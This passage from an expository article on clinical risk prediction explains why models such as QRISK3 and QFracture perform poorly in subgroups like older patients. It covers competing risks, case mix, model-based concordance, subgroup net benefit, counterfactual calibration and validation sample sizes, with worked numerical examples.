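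The Wells score, a simple tool for judging whether a patient has deep vein thrombosis, shows how large such a shift can be. Among the hospital outpatients used to develop it, 3% of those classed as low risk had a clot. Among low-risk patients in general practice, according to Riley and colleagues, 12% did. A family doctor who used a low score to rule out a clot would have been wrong about one time in eight. Riley and colleagues attribute the difference to how doctors in the two settings select and define suspected cases. The mix of predictor values also changed, so the baseline was probably not the only difference.

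### Predictor effects that change, and predictors that are missing

An error in baseline risk shifts predictions for everyone in a group by the same amount, but errors in the weights affect some patients more than others. There is strong evidence that the weight for blood pressure changes with age. *The Age-Specific Quantitative Effects of Metabolic Risk Factors on Cardiovascular Diseases* combined 99 cohorts with 1.38 million participants and found that the older the group, the smaller the relative increase in risk from higher blood pressure.

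If a model gives a predictor the same weight at all ages, that weight is a compromise, and it will be close to the correct value for the ages that supply most of the events. For example, a model might add 0.30 to LP for every 10 mmHg of blood pressure when the correct figure for people over 75 is 0.15. For two patients over 75 who differ only by 40 mmHg in blood pressure, the model would put the odds of the event 3.3 times as high in the patient with the higher pressure, when the true ratio is 1.8. If blood pressure were the only predictor, the calibration slope in this group would be 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. Such a slope looks like overfitting, but it would persist however many patients the researchers trained the model on.

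The model in this example still ranks people as well as is possible using blood pressure alone. Its C-statistic is low only because blood pressure distinguishes less well between higher-risk and lower-risk older people. With several predictors, the model can also rank people in the wrong order. If the effect of blood pressure weakens with age and the effect of diabetes does not, the model will rank some older people with high blood pressure above people with diabetes who are at greater risk.

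QRISK3 already includes interactions with age, terms that let a predictor's weight differ between younger and older patients. Predictor effects that change with age should therefore explain less of its decline in performance than they would in a model without these terms.

Risk factors such as smoking predict coronary heart disease less strongly at older ages, and some of this weakening may come from who is left to study. Simonetto, Rospleszcz and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk*, point out that people at high risk tend to have their heart attack early and so leave the group still free of the disease. Smokers leave at a higher rate than non-smokers, so the smokers who remain are unusually resistant.

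In an invented example, half of 1,000 smokers and half of 1,000 non-smokers have a hidden vulnerability to heart attacks. Over 20 years, 5% of the resistant non-smokers and 40% of the vulnerable ones have a heart attack. Smoking doubles both risks, to 10% and 80%. Overall, 45% of smokers and 22.5% of non-smokers have a heart attack in this period, a ratio of 2. Those who don't have one are 450 resistant and 100 vulnerable smokers, and 475 resistant and 300 vulnerable non-smokers. If each person's risk is the same over the next 20 years, 22.7% of these remaining smokers and 18.5% of the remaining non-smokers will have a heart attack. The ratio falls to 1.2, although smoking still doubles each person's risk.

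From published data, Simonetto and colleagues estimate that hidden variation of this kind could make the relative effects of risk factors look about half as large as they are for an individual. The estimate is rough, and its upper end assumes that hidden variation is the main reason death rates from heart disease rise more slowly at older ages. But the explanation hardly matters for prediction. The patients a doctor sees at 80 are those who have remained free of disease, and a risk-factor weight that was right for them at 50 will be too large.

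Leaving out a predictor can harm both calibration and ranking. If everyone in a subgroup has an illness that the model leaves out, the effect is the same as if the subgroup had a different baseline risk. If only some have it, the average prediction may be right, but predictions will be too low for patients with the illness and too high for the others, and the model can't separate the two groups.

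Few cardiovascular models include a measure of multimorbidity, the presence of several long-term illnesses in one person. Church, Poppe and Wells (2025), in *Scoping review of the use of multimorbidity variables in cardiovascular disease risk*, searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found only 14 studies of models that did. Four examined what the measure added, and only one of those was in people who did not yet have cardiovascular disease.

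The combination of a patient's illnesses may affect a model's accuracy more than their number. Church and colleagues cite an American study that tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, the cardiovascular model that American guidelines recommend, in older adults. The equations overestimated risk in people whose illnesses mainly affected the heart and metabolism. They underestimated it in people with poor cognition and in those who had joint disease, lung disease and depression together. Analysing everyone with several illnesses as one group would have averaged these errors together.

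### Competing risks

Follow-up often ends before the ten years are over, which researchers call censoring. The usual methods assume that a patient who leaves the data has the same future risk as a similar patient who stays. This is reasonable if the patient moved to another town, but false if the patient died of cancer, because they can no longer have a first heart attack.

A hypothetical group of 1,000 people aged 80 is followed for two five-year periods. For simplicity, the cardiovascular events in each period all occur at its start, before any deaths from other causes. In the first period, 100 people (10%) have an event, and then 400 others die of something else. Of the remaining 500, 50 (again 10%) have an event in the second period. The ten-year risk is therefore 15% (150 of 1,000).

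Treating the 400 deaths as ordinary censoring gives an overall risk of 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), based on the 10% risk observed in each period. That is 190 events among 1,000 people, 40 more than occurred. The extra 40 are 10% of the 400 people who died, because this calculation assumes that they would have continued to have events at the same rate as the survivors.

Among 1,000 people aged 50 with the same cardiovascular risk, perhaps only 10 would die of other causes in the first period. The second period would then begin with 890 people, of whom 89 would have an event. The true risk would be 18.9%, compared with a calculated risk of 19%. The same method therefore produces a negligible error in middle age and a larger one as the death rate from other causes rises.

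The 19% is the risk in an imaginary world where nobody dies of anything else, assuming that people who died of other causes would otherwise have had the same risk as the survivors. But an 80-year-old deciding whether to take a statin needs to know the actual risk, given that they may die of something else first.

Ahmed and colleagues studied 3,762 British men with no previous stroke. Within ten years, 366 had a stroke or mini-stroke and 900 died of other causes first. The ten-year risk of stroke or mini-stroke was 10.97% when deaths were treated as censoring and 9.73% when they were properly counted. In a smaller sample without cardiovascular disease, the difference between these estimates grew with age, reaching 4 percentage points in men over 75.

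A model that ignores competing deaths therefore overestimates risk, mostly in old and sick patients. It can also rank patients incorrectly, because many characteristics that raise the risk of the outcome also raise the risk of dying first. Livingstone and colleagues found in their QFracture study that death from other causes was four times as common as a major fracture in women aged 90 to 99, and almost ten times as common in men of that age. Once they allowed for these deaths, the observed fracture risk in the oldest groups stayed level or fell as QFracture's predicted risk rose. Apparently, the patients with the highest predictions were so frail that many died before they could have a fracture.

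The error is a bias caused by how the model handles deaths, so more data of the same kind would not help. A model that treats death as a separate outcome can reduce it.

### Differences in what the records contain

Gaps in records can also make a model predict too little risk, as happened with QFracture. Its developers looked for fractures in general practice records and death certificates, but not in hospital records. When Livingstone and colleagues added hospital admissions, they counted 4.22 major fractures per 1,000 person-years, compared with 2.45 in the developers' test data. Against this fuller count, QFracture predicted too few fractures in the population as a whole.

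Part of the difference comes from how fractures were recorded. Hospital records account for most of the extra hip fractures but only some of the extra major fractures at other sites, and general practices had probably become better at recording fractures by the time of the later study.

Earlier tests had found excellent calibration because their data were also missing fractures. Validation cannot reveal this kind of error when the training and test data both miss the same outcome. In older people, missing fractures and competing deaths bias the predictions in opposite directions. QFracture predicted too little risk in younger people and too much in the oldest people at high predicted risk, and a single overall ratio would average these errors together.

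If the records miss the same share of outcomes for all patients, the predicted risks are too low, but the ranking of patients doesn't change. If they miss outcomes more often in one group, the model underestimates that group's risk more than other people's and ranks its members too low. Chen and colleagues' decomposition can't detect this error because it treats the recorded outcomes as correct.

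Predictors can also be measured or defined differently between groups. Riley and colleagues mention blood tests run on different manufacturers' equipment, measurements taken before surgery in one place and after it in another, and different cut-offs for a "high" value. Researchers who use general practice records usually assume that a patient without a diagnosis code does not have the disease, but some patients have the disease and have not seen a doctor about it. A group that seldom sees a doctor will then look healthier than it is, and its predicted risks will be too low. Random errors in a predictor weaken its link with the outcome, which lowers the C-statistic and the calibration slope in the group with poorer records.

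### Few training examples

Even the average risk in a subgroup is hard to estimate from few patients. If 120 of 400 patients have an event, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 26% to 35%, but it widens to about 18% to 46% if there are only 40 patients and 12 have an event. Estimating a separate weight for each predictor in a group that small is even harder.

This affects simple and flexible models differently. A simple pooled model's weights come mainly from the majority, so its predictions for the minority are stable but may be biased. A flexible model can learn different weights for the minority, but it is more likely to overfit. When it does, its predictions spread more widely around their average, which lowers both the C-statistic and the calibration slope.

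Chen and colleagues measure the benefit of more data with a learning curve, which plots the error in a group against the number of training patients n. They fit the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where α and β describe how fast the error falls and δ is the level it approaches with unlimited data. If two groups have the same δ, more patients would eventually close the gap between them. If the values differ, some of the gap will remain.

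One study predicted death in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. As the training set grew, the error fell in all five ethnic groups, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed. But group size did not determine accuracy. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. The error was also clearly lower for Hispanic patients than for Black patients, even though about one in ten patients died in both groups.

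The model misclassified 12% to 30% of cancer patients and 5% to 20% of heart patients, depending on their ethnic group. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because some groups were small. The whole dataset contained only about 570 Asian patients, for example, and far fewer with cancer.

### Outcomes that the data cannot predict

Even a model with the right weights and unlimited training data would make errors, because its predictors do not fully determine what happens to a patient. This noise does not necessarily make the model poorly calibrated. If a model predicts a 30% risk for a group in which 30% of patients have the event, its prediction is correct for the group as a whole, even if nothing in the data shows which patients will have the event.

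The available predictors seem to add little to age in predicting older people's risk. *Development and validation of a risk prediction algorithm for high-risk populations* reports how well traditional risk factors and a genetic score together rank people of the same age by cardiovascular risk, with a C-statistic of 0.63 in younger men and 0.57 in people aged 60 or over. By the formula for case mix, 0.57 corresponds to a spread of only 0.25.

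Noise depends on what doctors have measured, so some of it can be removed by measuring more. Simonetto and colleagues used the same formula in reverse to estimate how much of the variation in coronary risk different measurements capture. Traditional risk factors accounted for a variance of roughly 1 on the log scale. Scans of calcium in the coronary arteries added 0.4 to 0.5, and a more detailed scan that shows narrowed arteries added about as much again. Increasing the variance from 1 to 2 would raise the C-statistic from 0.76 to 0.84.

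That is a large gain, but the value of the detailed scan is hard to judge because many studies of it followed patients whose doctors had seen the results and could act on them. The calcium studies also covered a wide range of ages, so the gain among people over 75 could be quite different.

### Which causes can be removed?

| Cause | Part of the error | What could remove or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
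| Narrow case mix | None, if the risks are right | Only predictors that vary within the group |
| Different baseline risk | Bias | A model with a separate baseline for the group |
| Changed predictor effects | Bias | A model whose weights can differ between groups |
| Missing predictors | Noise, and bias if the group differs in them | Measuring them |
| Competing deaths | Bias | A model that counts death as a separate outcome |
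| Incomplete or inconsistent records | Bias and noise | Better records, then a new or recalibrated model |
| Few training patients | Variance | More patients from the group |
| Outcomes that no available data predict | Noise | New kinds of measurement, if they exist |

It is difficult to tell which row of the table applies. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining the model on bootstrap samples. Bias and noise are hard to separate when there are many predictors, because nobody knows the best possible prediction, and the δ of a learning curve includes both. Comparing two models on the same patients partly solves this problem. Chen and colleagues note that the noise is then identical and cancels out, so any difference between the models that remains after allowing for variance must be due to bias.

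QRISK3 performs poorly in women aged 75 to 84, and a shortage of patients is an unlikely explanation because its training data were so large. CRISK, which uses the same predictors but allows for competing deaths, was better calibrated in older women. However, it ranked women aged 75 to 84 by risk about as weakly, with a C-statistic of 0.614 compared with QRISK3's 0.613. When Livingstone and colleagues added the Charlson index to CRISK, the C-statistic rose only to 0.616. Much of QRISK3's overestimation in these women therefore seems to be bias that a different model can reduce. The weak ranking seems to come more from narrow case mix and noise, and improving it would take predictors that doctors do not yet routinely record.

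## Which measures show a subgroup failure, and which comparisons mislead?

A narrow case mix lowers the C-statistic even when every predicted risk is correct, so QRISK3's C-statistic of 0.613 in women aged 75 to 84 does not by itself show that any woman's predicted risk is wrong. The C-statistic can also miss errors, because within a subgroup it compares members only with each other.

A model can rank patients correctly within each group but wrongly across groups. Suppose one patient in a subgroup has a predicted risk of 6% and has a heart attack, while another has a predicted risk of 4% and does not. Outside the subgroup, a patient at 12% has a heart attack and a patient at 8% does not. The C-statistic is a perfect 1 in each group but 0.75 for all four patients together, because the patient at 6% who had a heart attack ranks below the patient at 8% who did not. With a treatment threshold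 of 7%, a doctor would treat the patient at 8% but not the one at 6%. Researchers can find such errors by comparing patients who had heart attacks in one group with patients who did not in the other, or by checking calibration within each group.

### Separating case mix from wrong weights

*A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, 2016) derives the model-based concordance (mbc) to distinguish a narrow case mix from wrong model weights. The mbc is the C-statistic expected in a group if every predicted risk were correct. It is calculated from the patients' predicted risks, without using their outcomes.

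If the risks are correct, the chance that patient i has the event and patient j does not is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ). The mbc adds up these chances over the pairs in which i has the higher predicted risk, and divides by the sum over all pairs:

mbc = Σ_{pᵢ > pⱼ} pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) / Σ_{i ≠ j} pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

Pairs with equal predicted risks count half in the numerator. For three patients with predicted risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, the numerator is 0.86 and the denominator is 1.12, so the model-based concordance (mbc) is 0.77.

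A fall in the model-based concordance (mbc) from the whole population to the subgroup measures the effect of case mix. A gap between the subgroup's mbc and its actual C-statistic means that the model's weights do not fit the subgroup. For women aged 75 to 84, an mbc near 0.61 would indicate that case mix explains QRISK3's weak ranking, while a much higher mbc would indicate a problem with the weights.

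Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, give an invented example of a model with one predictor. They compare its C-statistic with its model-based C-statistic (mbc), which is calculated from the predicted risks alone. Both are 0.740 in the population the model came from. Halving the spread of the predictor lowers both to 0.641. Halving the predictor's true effect instead lowers the C-statistic to 0.641 but leaves the mbc at 0.740, because the predicted risks have not changed. With both changes, the mbc is 0.641 and the C-statistic is 0.584. Case mix then accounts for the 0.099 fall in the mbc, and the model's wrong weight for the predictor accounts for the 0.057 gap between the mbc and the C-statistic.

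Real data can be just as deceptive. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, trained a model on one trial of patients with traumatic brain injury and tested it in 14 other studies. It predicts death within six months from age, movement responses and the reaction of the pupils to light. In the training data its C-statistic was 0.71 and its linear predictor had a standard deviation of 0.80. Three of the 14 tests show how differently similar-looking results can arise:

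| Study | Spread of linear predictor | mbc | Actual C-statistic | C-statistic after refitting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The C-statistics in SLIN and HIT II are almost the same. In SLIN, the patients resembled one another more, and new weights would gain nothing. The HIT II patients were more varied than the training patients, so the model should have ranked them better than before. Refitting the weights to the HIT II data recovers only half of the shortfall. The rest remains because the three predictors said less about survival in that study than the model assumes. In APOE the predictors mattered more than the model assumes, so its predictions were probably too close together, although a C-statistic of 0.85 looks excellent. (The refitted values are slightly flattering,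 since Nieboer and colleagues calculated them on the same patients they used for refitting.)

These were separate studies, but the arithmetic is the same for an age band within one population. However, when Sadatsafavi and colleagues made all the predicted odds wrong by the same factor, the mbc hardly moved away from the actual C-statistic, so comparing the two would not reveal a subgroup with a different baseline risk.

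A second version, the calibrated mbc, first corrects the predictions with the group's own calibration intercept and slope, so it reflects both case mix and the overall validity of the weights. In the 2016 simulations, the calibrated mbc stayed at the true value as more patients had incomplete follow-up, while Harrell's C rose. The calibrated mbc is therefore useful when subgroups differ in length of follow-up, provided the predictors' relative effects are constant over time.

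The calibrated mbc is also steadier in small groups. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) simulated 40 hospitals with 200 patients each and shrank each hospital's intercept and slope towards the average. The calibrated mbc had a typical error of 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the ordinary C-statistic. But shrinkage makes the worst group look better than it is, which is a problem when the purpose is to find failures. In the hospital with the lowest true value, 0.664, the estimate was on average 0.051 too high.

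### Whether the risks are right

A narrow case mix does not in itself worsen the E/O ratio, the calibration slope or the calibration curve, but researchers need to calculate them within the subgroup. If the curve for the whole population is perfect, one in ten of all patients with a predicted risk of 10% has the event, but the rate could be 15% in one half of those patients and 5% in the other.

Statisticians call a model moderately calibrated if its overall calibration curve is perfect. Strong calibration would require the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of patient characteristics, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider unrealistic in practice. Requiring a separate curve for patients over 75 to be perfect as well is stricter than moderate calibration but less strict than strong calibration.

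The calibration curve can reveal errors that the E/O ratio and slope miss. In one of Sadatsafavi and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 patients per sample, the prediction errors followed an S-shaped pattern that left the slope roughly unchanged. A test of the intercept and slope detected the errors in 22% of samples. Two methods that are sensitive to the shape of the errors, including their own, detected them in more than 99%.

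Collins and colleagues point out that how large an error must be to count as a failure is a matter of judgement. An error near a treatment threshold matters more than an equal one far from it. Good calibration is also not enough, because a model that gives every patient over 75 the average risk for that age group has an E/O ratio of 1 in that group but cannot identify which of those patients are at higher risk.

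### Scores that rise and fall with the outcome

Like the Brier score, the log loss measures how far predictions are from outcomes, and lower is better. For a patient with predicted risk p, it is −ln(p) if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Both scores reflect ranking as well as calibration.

Even a model that predicts every true risk correctly has an expected Brier score and log loss above zero, because outcomes are partly random. These minimum scores depend on how common the event is. If everyone in a group has a true risk of 5%, correct predictions have an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.048, and an expected log loss of 0.20. At a true risk of 30%, the figures are 0.21 and 0.61. The second group's scores are three to four times as high, even though the predicted risks are correct in both groups.

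Selder and colleagues give this warning about their own subgroup table for the Amsterdam cardiology model, where the Brier score was 0.20 in patients with severe kidney disease and 0.12 overall.

The table also includes the AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision (the share of flagged patients who have the event) against sensitivity. The AUPRC was 0.64 in patients with severe kidney disease and 0.42 overall, but random ranking gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the event rate, which was 42% in the kidney patients and 17% overall. The model looks worse in the kidney patients by the Brier score and better by the AUPRC, in both cases because the event is more common among them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* advises against treating the AUPRC as a better measure of discrimination for rare outcomes, partly because it depends on the event rate.

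The Brier score and log loss remain useful for comparing two models on the same patients. Both are proper scores, so no set of predicted risks scores better on average than the true risks. Accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, lacks this property at most clinical thresholds. If 5% of a group have the event, a model that labels everyone low-risk is 95% accurate.

### Why the best possible model can have unequal scores

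Sensitivity and the false positive rate (the share of patients without the event whom the model flags) also differ between groups with different risks. In an invented example, every patient has a true risk of either 4% or 20%, and the model predicts it correctly. The risk is 20% for 100 of 1,000 younger patients and 600 of 1,000 older patients. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more.

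In the younger group, 20 of the 56 events are in treated patients, so sensitivity is 36%. In the older group, sensitivity is 88% (120 of 136 events). The false positive rate is 8% in the younger group and 56% in the older group. Every predicted risk is correct, but these figures alone could lead a reader to conclude that the model misses disease in the young and leads to overtreatment of the old. Raising sensitivity in the younger group would mean treating people whose risk is 4%.

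Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group, and many researchers treat unequal results as a sign of unfairness. Pfohl and colleagues consider what such an evaluation would show for the best possible model, which gives the true average risk for each combination of predictors and group.

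1. A score such as sensitivity or log loss depends on how predicted risks and outcomes occur together within a group.
2. Under the best possible model, a predicted risk of 20% means the same in every group: one in five patients has the event.
3. The groups can still contain different proportions of patients at 4%, 20% and every other level of risk.
4. If they do, their scores will generally differ, and this difference in true risks explains the whole gap.

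They considered several ways in which groups can differ. Older patients might have different predictor values from younger patients but the same risk at any given values. They might instead have a different risk at the same values. Or a disease might be equally common in both groups but cause different symptoms. Even the best possible predictions did not guarantee equal scores for the groups in any of these situations.

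A health service that demands equal scores may therefore reject the most accurate model available. Often the easiest way to equalise scores is to make predictions worse in the group where they were good, without helping patients in either group. Equal scores also do not prove that a model is good, because patients in one group may be easier to predict, and this can mask the model's errors in that group.

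The argument has limits that matter for older and sicker patients. "Best possible" means best with the recorded predictors, so better records could still improve predictions for a group whose records are poor. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that the data represent the intended patients and record their outcomes without bias. The data behind QFracture did not meet this assumption because they were missing fractures.

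One proposed way to explain a gap is a controlled comparison. Researchers weight the whole population to match the subgroup on some characteristic, such as predictor values, and then compare the model's performance in the two. In the invented example, weighting all 2,000 patients so that 60% have a 20% risk gives a sensitivity of 88%, the same as in the older group. The gap disappears because the groups differed only in their predictors. Matching on predicted risk instead tests whether a given prediction means the same in the subgroup as elsewhere.

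However, a model can still be poor even if the gap disappears. If patients with the same predictors have the same risk in both groups, even a terrible model will pass the first comparison as long as it ignores group membership. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using their method alongside ordinary subgroup results.

In their simulations, adding group membership to the model generally improved both log loss and net benefit when membership carried extra information about risk. But sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse, so neither of these alone could show that the model had improved.

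### Net benefit in a subgroup

Written as a formula, net benefit is

NB(t) = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of treated patients who would have the event, FP is the number of treated patients who would not, N is the group size, and t is the treatment threshold.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients over 75, the event will occur in 150, and the threshold is 10%. The original model underestimates the group's risk. A recalibrated version raises all the predictions but keeps the patients in the same order.

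| Strategy | Treated, would have the event | Treated, would not | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 150 | 850 | 56 |
| Original model | 85 | 315 | 50 |
| Recalibrated model | 135 | 565 | 72 |

At this threshold, using the original model in this group is worse than treating everybody, so doctors would be better off ignoring it. The C-statistic is the same for both versions, so it can't show the problem.

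Comparing older patients with younger ones would not show the failure either. Suppose 30 of 1,000 younger patients will have the event and the original model selects 60 patients, including 12 of the 30. Its net benefit is 7 per 1,000, far below the 50 in older patients. But treating all the younger patients would give −78, so the model is useful to them. Net benefit is higher in the older group mainly because that group has more events to prevent.

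Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace the difficulty to a term that the usual formula leaves out. The full calculation of a policy's value includes the harm from the disease itself. That term is the same for every model in one population, so it drops out when researchers compare models, but it differs between groups. They put it back:

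sNB(t) = 1 − π + λ × NB(t)

Here π is the proportion of the group who would have the event without treatment, and λ is the proportion of those events that treatment prevents. A value of 1 means the disease no longer burdens the group.

They applied this to models of five-year diabetes risk in 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research database. The threshold for referral to a diet and exercise programme was 15%, and λ was 0.58. With no referrals, the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people was 9,801 in White participants, 9,572 in Black participants and 9,380 in Asian participants. Using a model that included ethnicity raised these figures by 7, 25 and 55. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated Asian participants' risk, and their net benefit was 32 lower.

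The first set of numbers reflects how common diabetes is, and only the changes reflect what the model does. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants, by 25 per 10,000, but it left both groups worse off. The size of the model's benefit depends on the assumption that the programme works equally well in every ethnic group. The results for Asian and Black participants also come from only 2.1% and 1.6% of the data.

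Better calibration does not always increase net benefit, because correcting a patient's risk estimate changes treatment only if the estimate crosses the treatment threshold. In *Clinical Utility Gains from Incorporating Comorbidity and Geographic Location Information*, Xu, Foryciarz and colleagues (2022) retrained a version of the Pooled Cohort Equations on insurance claims from 2.5 million Americans, then added kidney disease, rheumatoid arthritis and place of residence as predictors. In about a million held-out patients, calibration improved overall and in subgroups, but net benefit improved only in underrepresented subgroups, such as patients with either disease. Because the average patient gained little, a reader who saw only the overall results could have concluded that the changes were not worthwhile.

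The decision threshold needs as much scrutiny as the model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* gives the example of ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A threshold of 5% means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while 40% means accepting three for every two necessary ones. Frail patients may be harmed more by unnecessary treatment, so a threshold that suits the whole population may not suit them. A decision curve, which plots net benefit across the plausible range of thresholds, avoids relying on a single value.

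### Choosing the comparison

Comparing a subgroup with the whole population is easiest, and it is a reasonable way to find groups that need a closer look. But differences in the C-statistic, Brier score, sensitivity and net benefit reflect both the model's errors and differences between the patients. For calibration, the natural standard is agreement between predicted and observed risks in the subgroup, regardless of how well the model performs elsewhere.

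The best achievable performance in the subgroup would be a fairer standard, but it is unknown. Refitting the weights, as Nieboer and colleagues did, estimates it for one set of predictors and one type of model. Another type of model might do better, and in a small group the refitted result will be too optimistic. Comparing two existing models on the same patients is more reliable, but both may be bad, so treating everybody and treating nobody belong in the comparison too.

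Whether a model has failed also depends on which patients it is intended for. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict death after catheter-based heart valve replacement. They divided patients in a Dutch heart registry by how closely they resembled the patients used to train the models. Some models that looked poor overall performed as expected in patients similar to the training patients. Others looked acceptable overall but had clinically relevant deficits in particular subgroups.

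Poor results in unusual patients are less worrying if a hospital will use the model only on patients like those it was trained on. But a hospital that will use it on the unusual patients needs to know how well it performs on them, without adjusting for their differences. For example, knowing that QRISK3 would rank people well if their ages varied more does not help a doctor treating an 80-year-old.

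### When treatment changes the outcome

Even a calibration check can mislead if doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 12% risk for each of 1,000 patients in a subgroup, and 800 of them take a statin that cuts their risk by a quarter, to 9%. The treated patients will have 72 events and the rest will have 24, for a total of 96. The model predicted 120, so the E/O ratio is 1.25 and the model appears to overestimate risk.

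Recalibrating the model to the observed events would do harm, because the new prediction would be 9.6%, just below NICE's 10% threshold. Similar patients would no longer qualify for a statin, and their risk would go back up to 12%. A subgroup that receives more treatment than others will show a larger false error of this kind.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, which uses the measure to search for failing subgroups, therefore compare predictions with Y⁰, the outcome a patient would have without the treatment. The counterfactual discrepancy in a group is

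δ⁰ = E[Y⁰ − predicted risk | group]

The model underestimates untreated risk when the value is positive and overestimates it when the value is negative. In the example, the ordinary discrepancy is 9.6% − 12%, or −2.4 percentage points, and the counterfactual discrepancy is zero.

Nobody observes Y⁰ in treated patients, so Neher and Wolfson estimate it with two models. One predicts the outcome m of untreated patients from their characteristics, and the other predicts each patient's propensity e to receive treatment. The standard way to combine them is

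Ŷ⁰ = m + (1 − D)(Y − m)/(1 − e)

where D is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and Y is the observed outcome. Treated patients simply receive the prediction m. For untreated patients, the formula adds a correction for the error in m, which counts more heavily if similar patients usually receive treatment.

With m = 0.12 and e = 0.8, the average of Ŷ⁰ over the 1,000 patients is 12%, the correct value. If the outcome model were wrong and gave 8%, the average would still be 12%, because the outcomes of the 200 untreated patients would correct the error. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either model is correct.

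The method also needs assumptions that more data of the same kind cannot guarantee. The recorded characteristics must capture every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. If doctors tend not to prescribe statins to frail patients, and the records do not measure frailty, the untreated patients will be at higher risk than the treated patients would have been without treatment. The method will then overestimate untreated risk and may make the model's predictions appear too low when they are not. The treatment must also be well defined, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome.

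The right target depends on what the model is for. Untreated risk suits a decision about starting a statin. But a hospital deciding which patients can safely skip appointments needs their risk under the care they will actually receive, so the relevant measure is the ordinary discrepancy between predicted and observed outcomes.

Finally, every kind of patient in the subgroup must have some chance of going untreated. At a treatment propensity of 0.8, each untreated patient's correction has a weight of 5, but at 0.98 the weight is 50, and a few outcomes can determine the result. The model's predictions for treated patients therefore become harder to check as doctors follow it more closely. If doctors treated everyone above the threshold, there would be no untreated patients above it, and the estimate would rely on extrapolation from patients at lower risk.

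## When is an apparent failure only chance?

Suppose a model has a C-statistic of 0.80 in a whole population and 0.75 in a subgroup of 200 patients, 20 of whom had the outcome. The drop may mean nothing. Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error (SE) of the C-statistic, which is the typical size of its chance error:

SE = √{[C(1 − C) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − C²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − C²)] / (n₁n₀)}

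n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with and without the outcome, Q₁ is C/(2 − C), and Q₂ is 2C²/(1 + C). In the example, the SE is 0.065 and the 95% confidence interval (the estimate ± 1.96 SEs) runs from 0.62 to 0.88. The model could be ranking these patients as well as QRISK3 ranks all women (C = 0.86), or almost as badly as QRISK3 ranks women aged 75 to 84 (C = 0.61). With ten times the data, the interval would run from 0.71 to 0.79.

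The margin of error depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. The 20 events and 180 non-events form 3,600 pairs, but each event appears in 180 of them, so one unusual patient affects many pairs. Adding 180 non-events would shrink the margin only from 0.128 to 0.126, while adding 20 events would shrink it to 0.092.

Calibration estimates are just as uncertain. If a model predicts 20 events among 200 patients and 20 occur, the ratio of expected to observed events (E/O) is 1.00, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 1.52.

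In the American insurance claims study, the AUC was 0.70 for patients with end-stage kidney disease and 0.80 overall. The subgroup had only about 31 deaths, so the confidence interval for its AUC is roughly 0.60 to 0.80. With so few deaths, even a gap of 0.10 is hard to distinguish from chance.

### How many patients a check needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They concluded that an external validation needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe a similar rule of thumb of 100 events and 100 non-events for the C-statistic and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve.

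They also simulated samples below that level, using a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. They assumed that all its predicted risks were correct and simulated outcomes for 100 samples of 100 patients. Each sample had about 43 events. For patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. Many of these curves would have suggested a serious calibration failure, although the model was correctly calibrated.

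Riley and colleagues treat the rules of thumb only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They recommend choosing an acceptable interval width for each performance measure, calculating the sample size required to achieve each width, and using the largest.

For the C-statistic, Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, reduced this calculation to one formula. It uses a different standard error, by Newcombe, which gives a slightly narrower interval in the opening example (0.64 to 0.86). If φ is the proportion of patients with the outcome, the number of patients needed is

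N = [Aδ + √(A²δ² + 16A(1 − δ))] / 4

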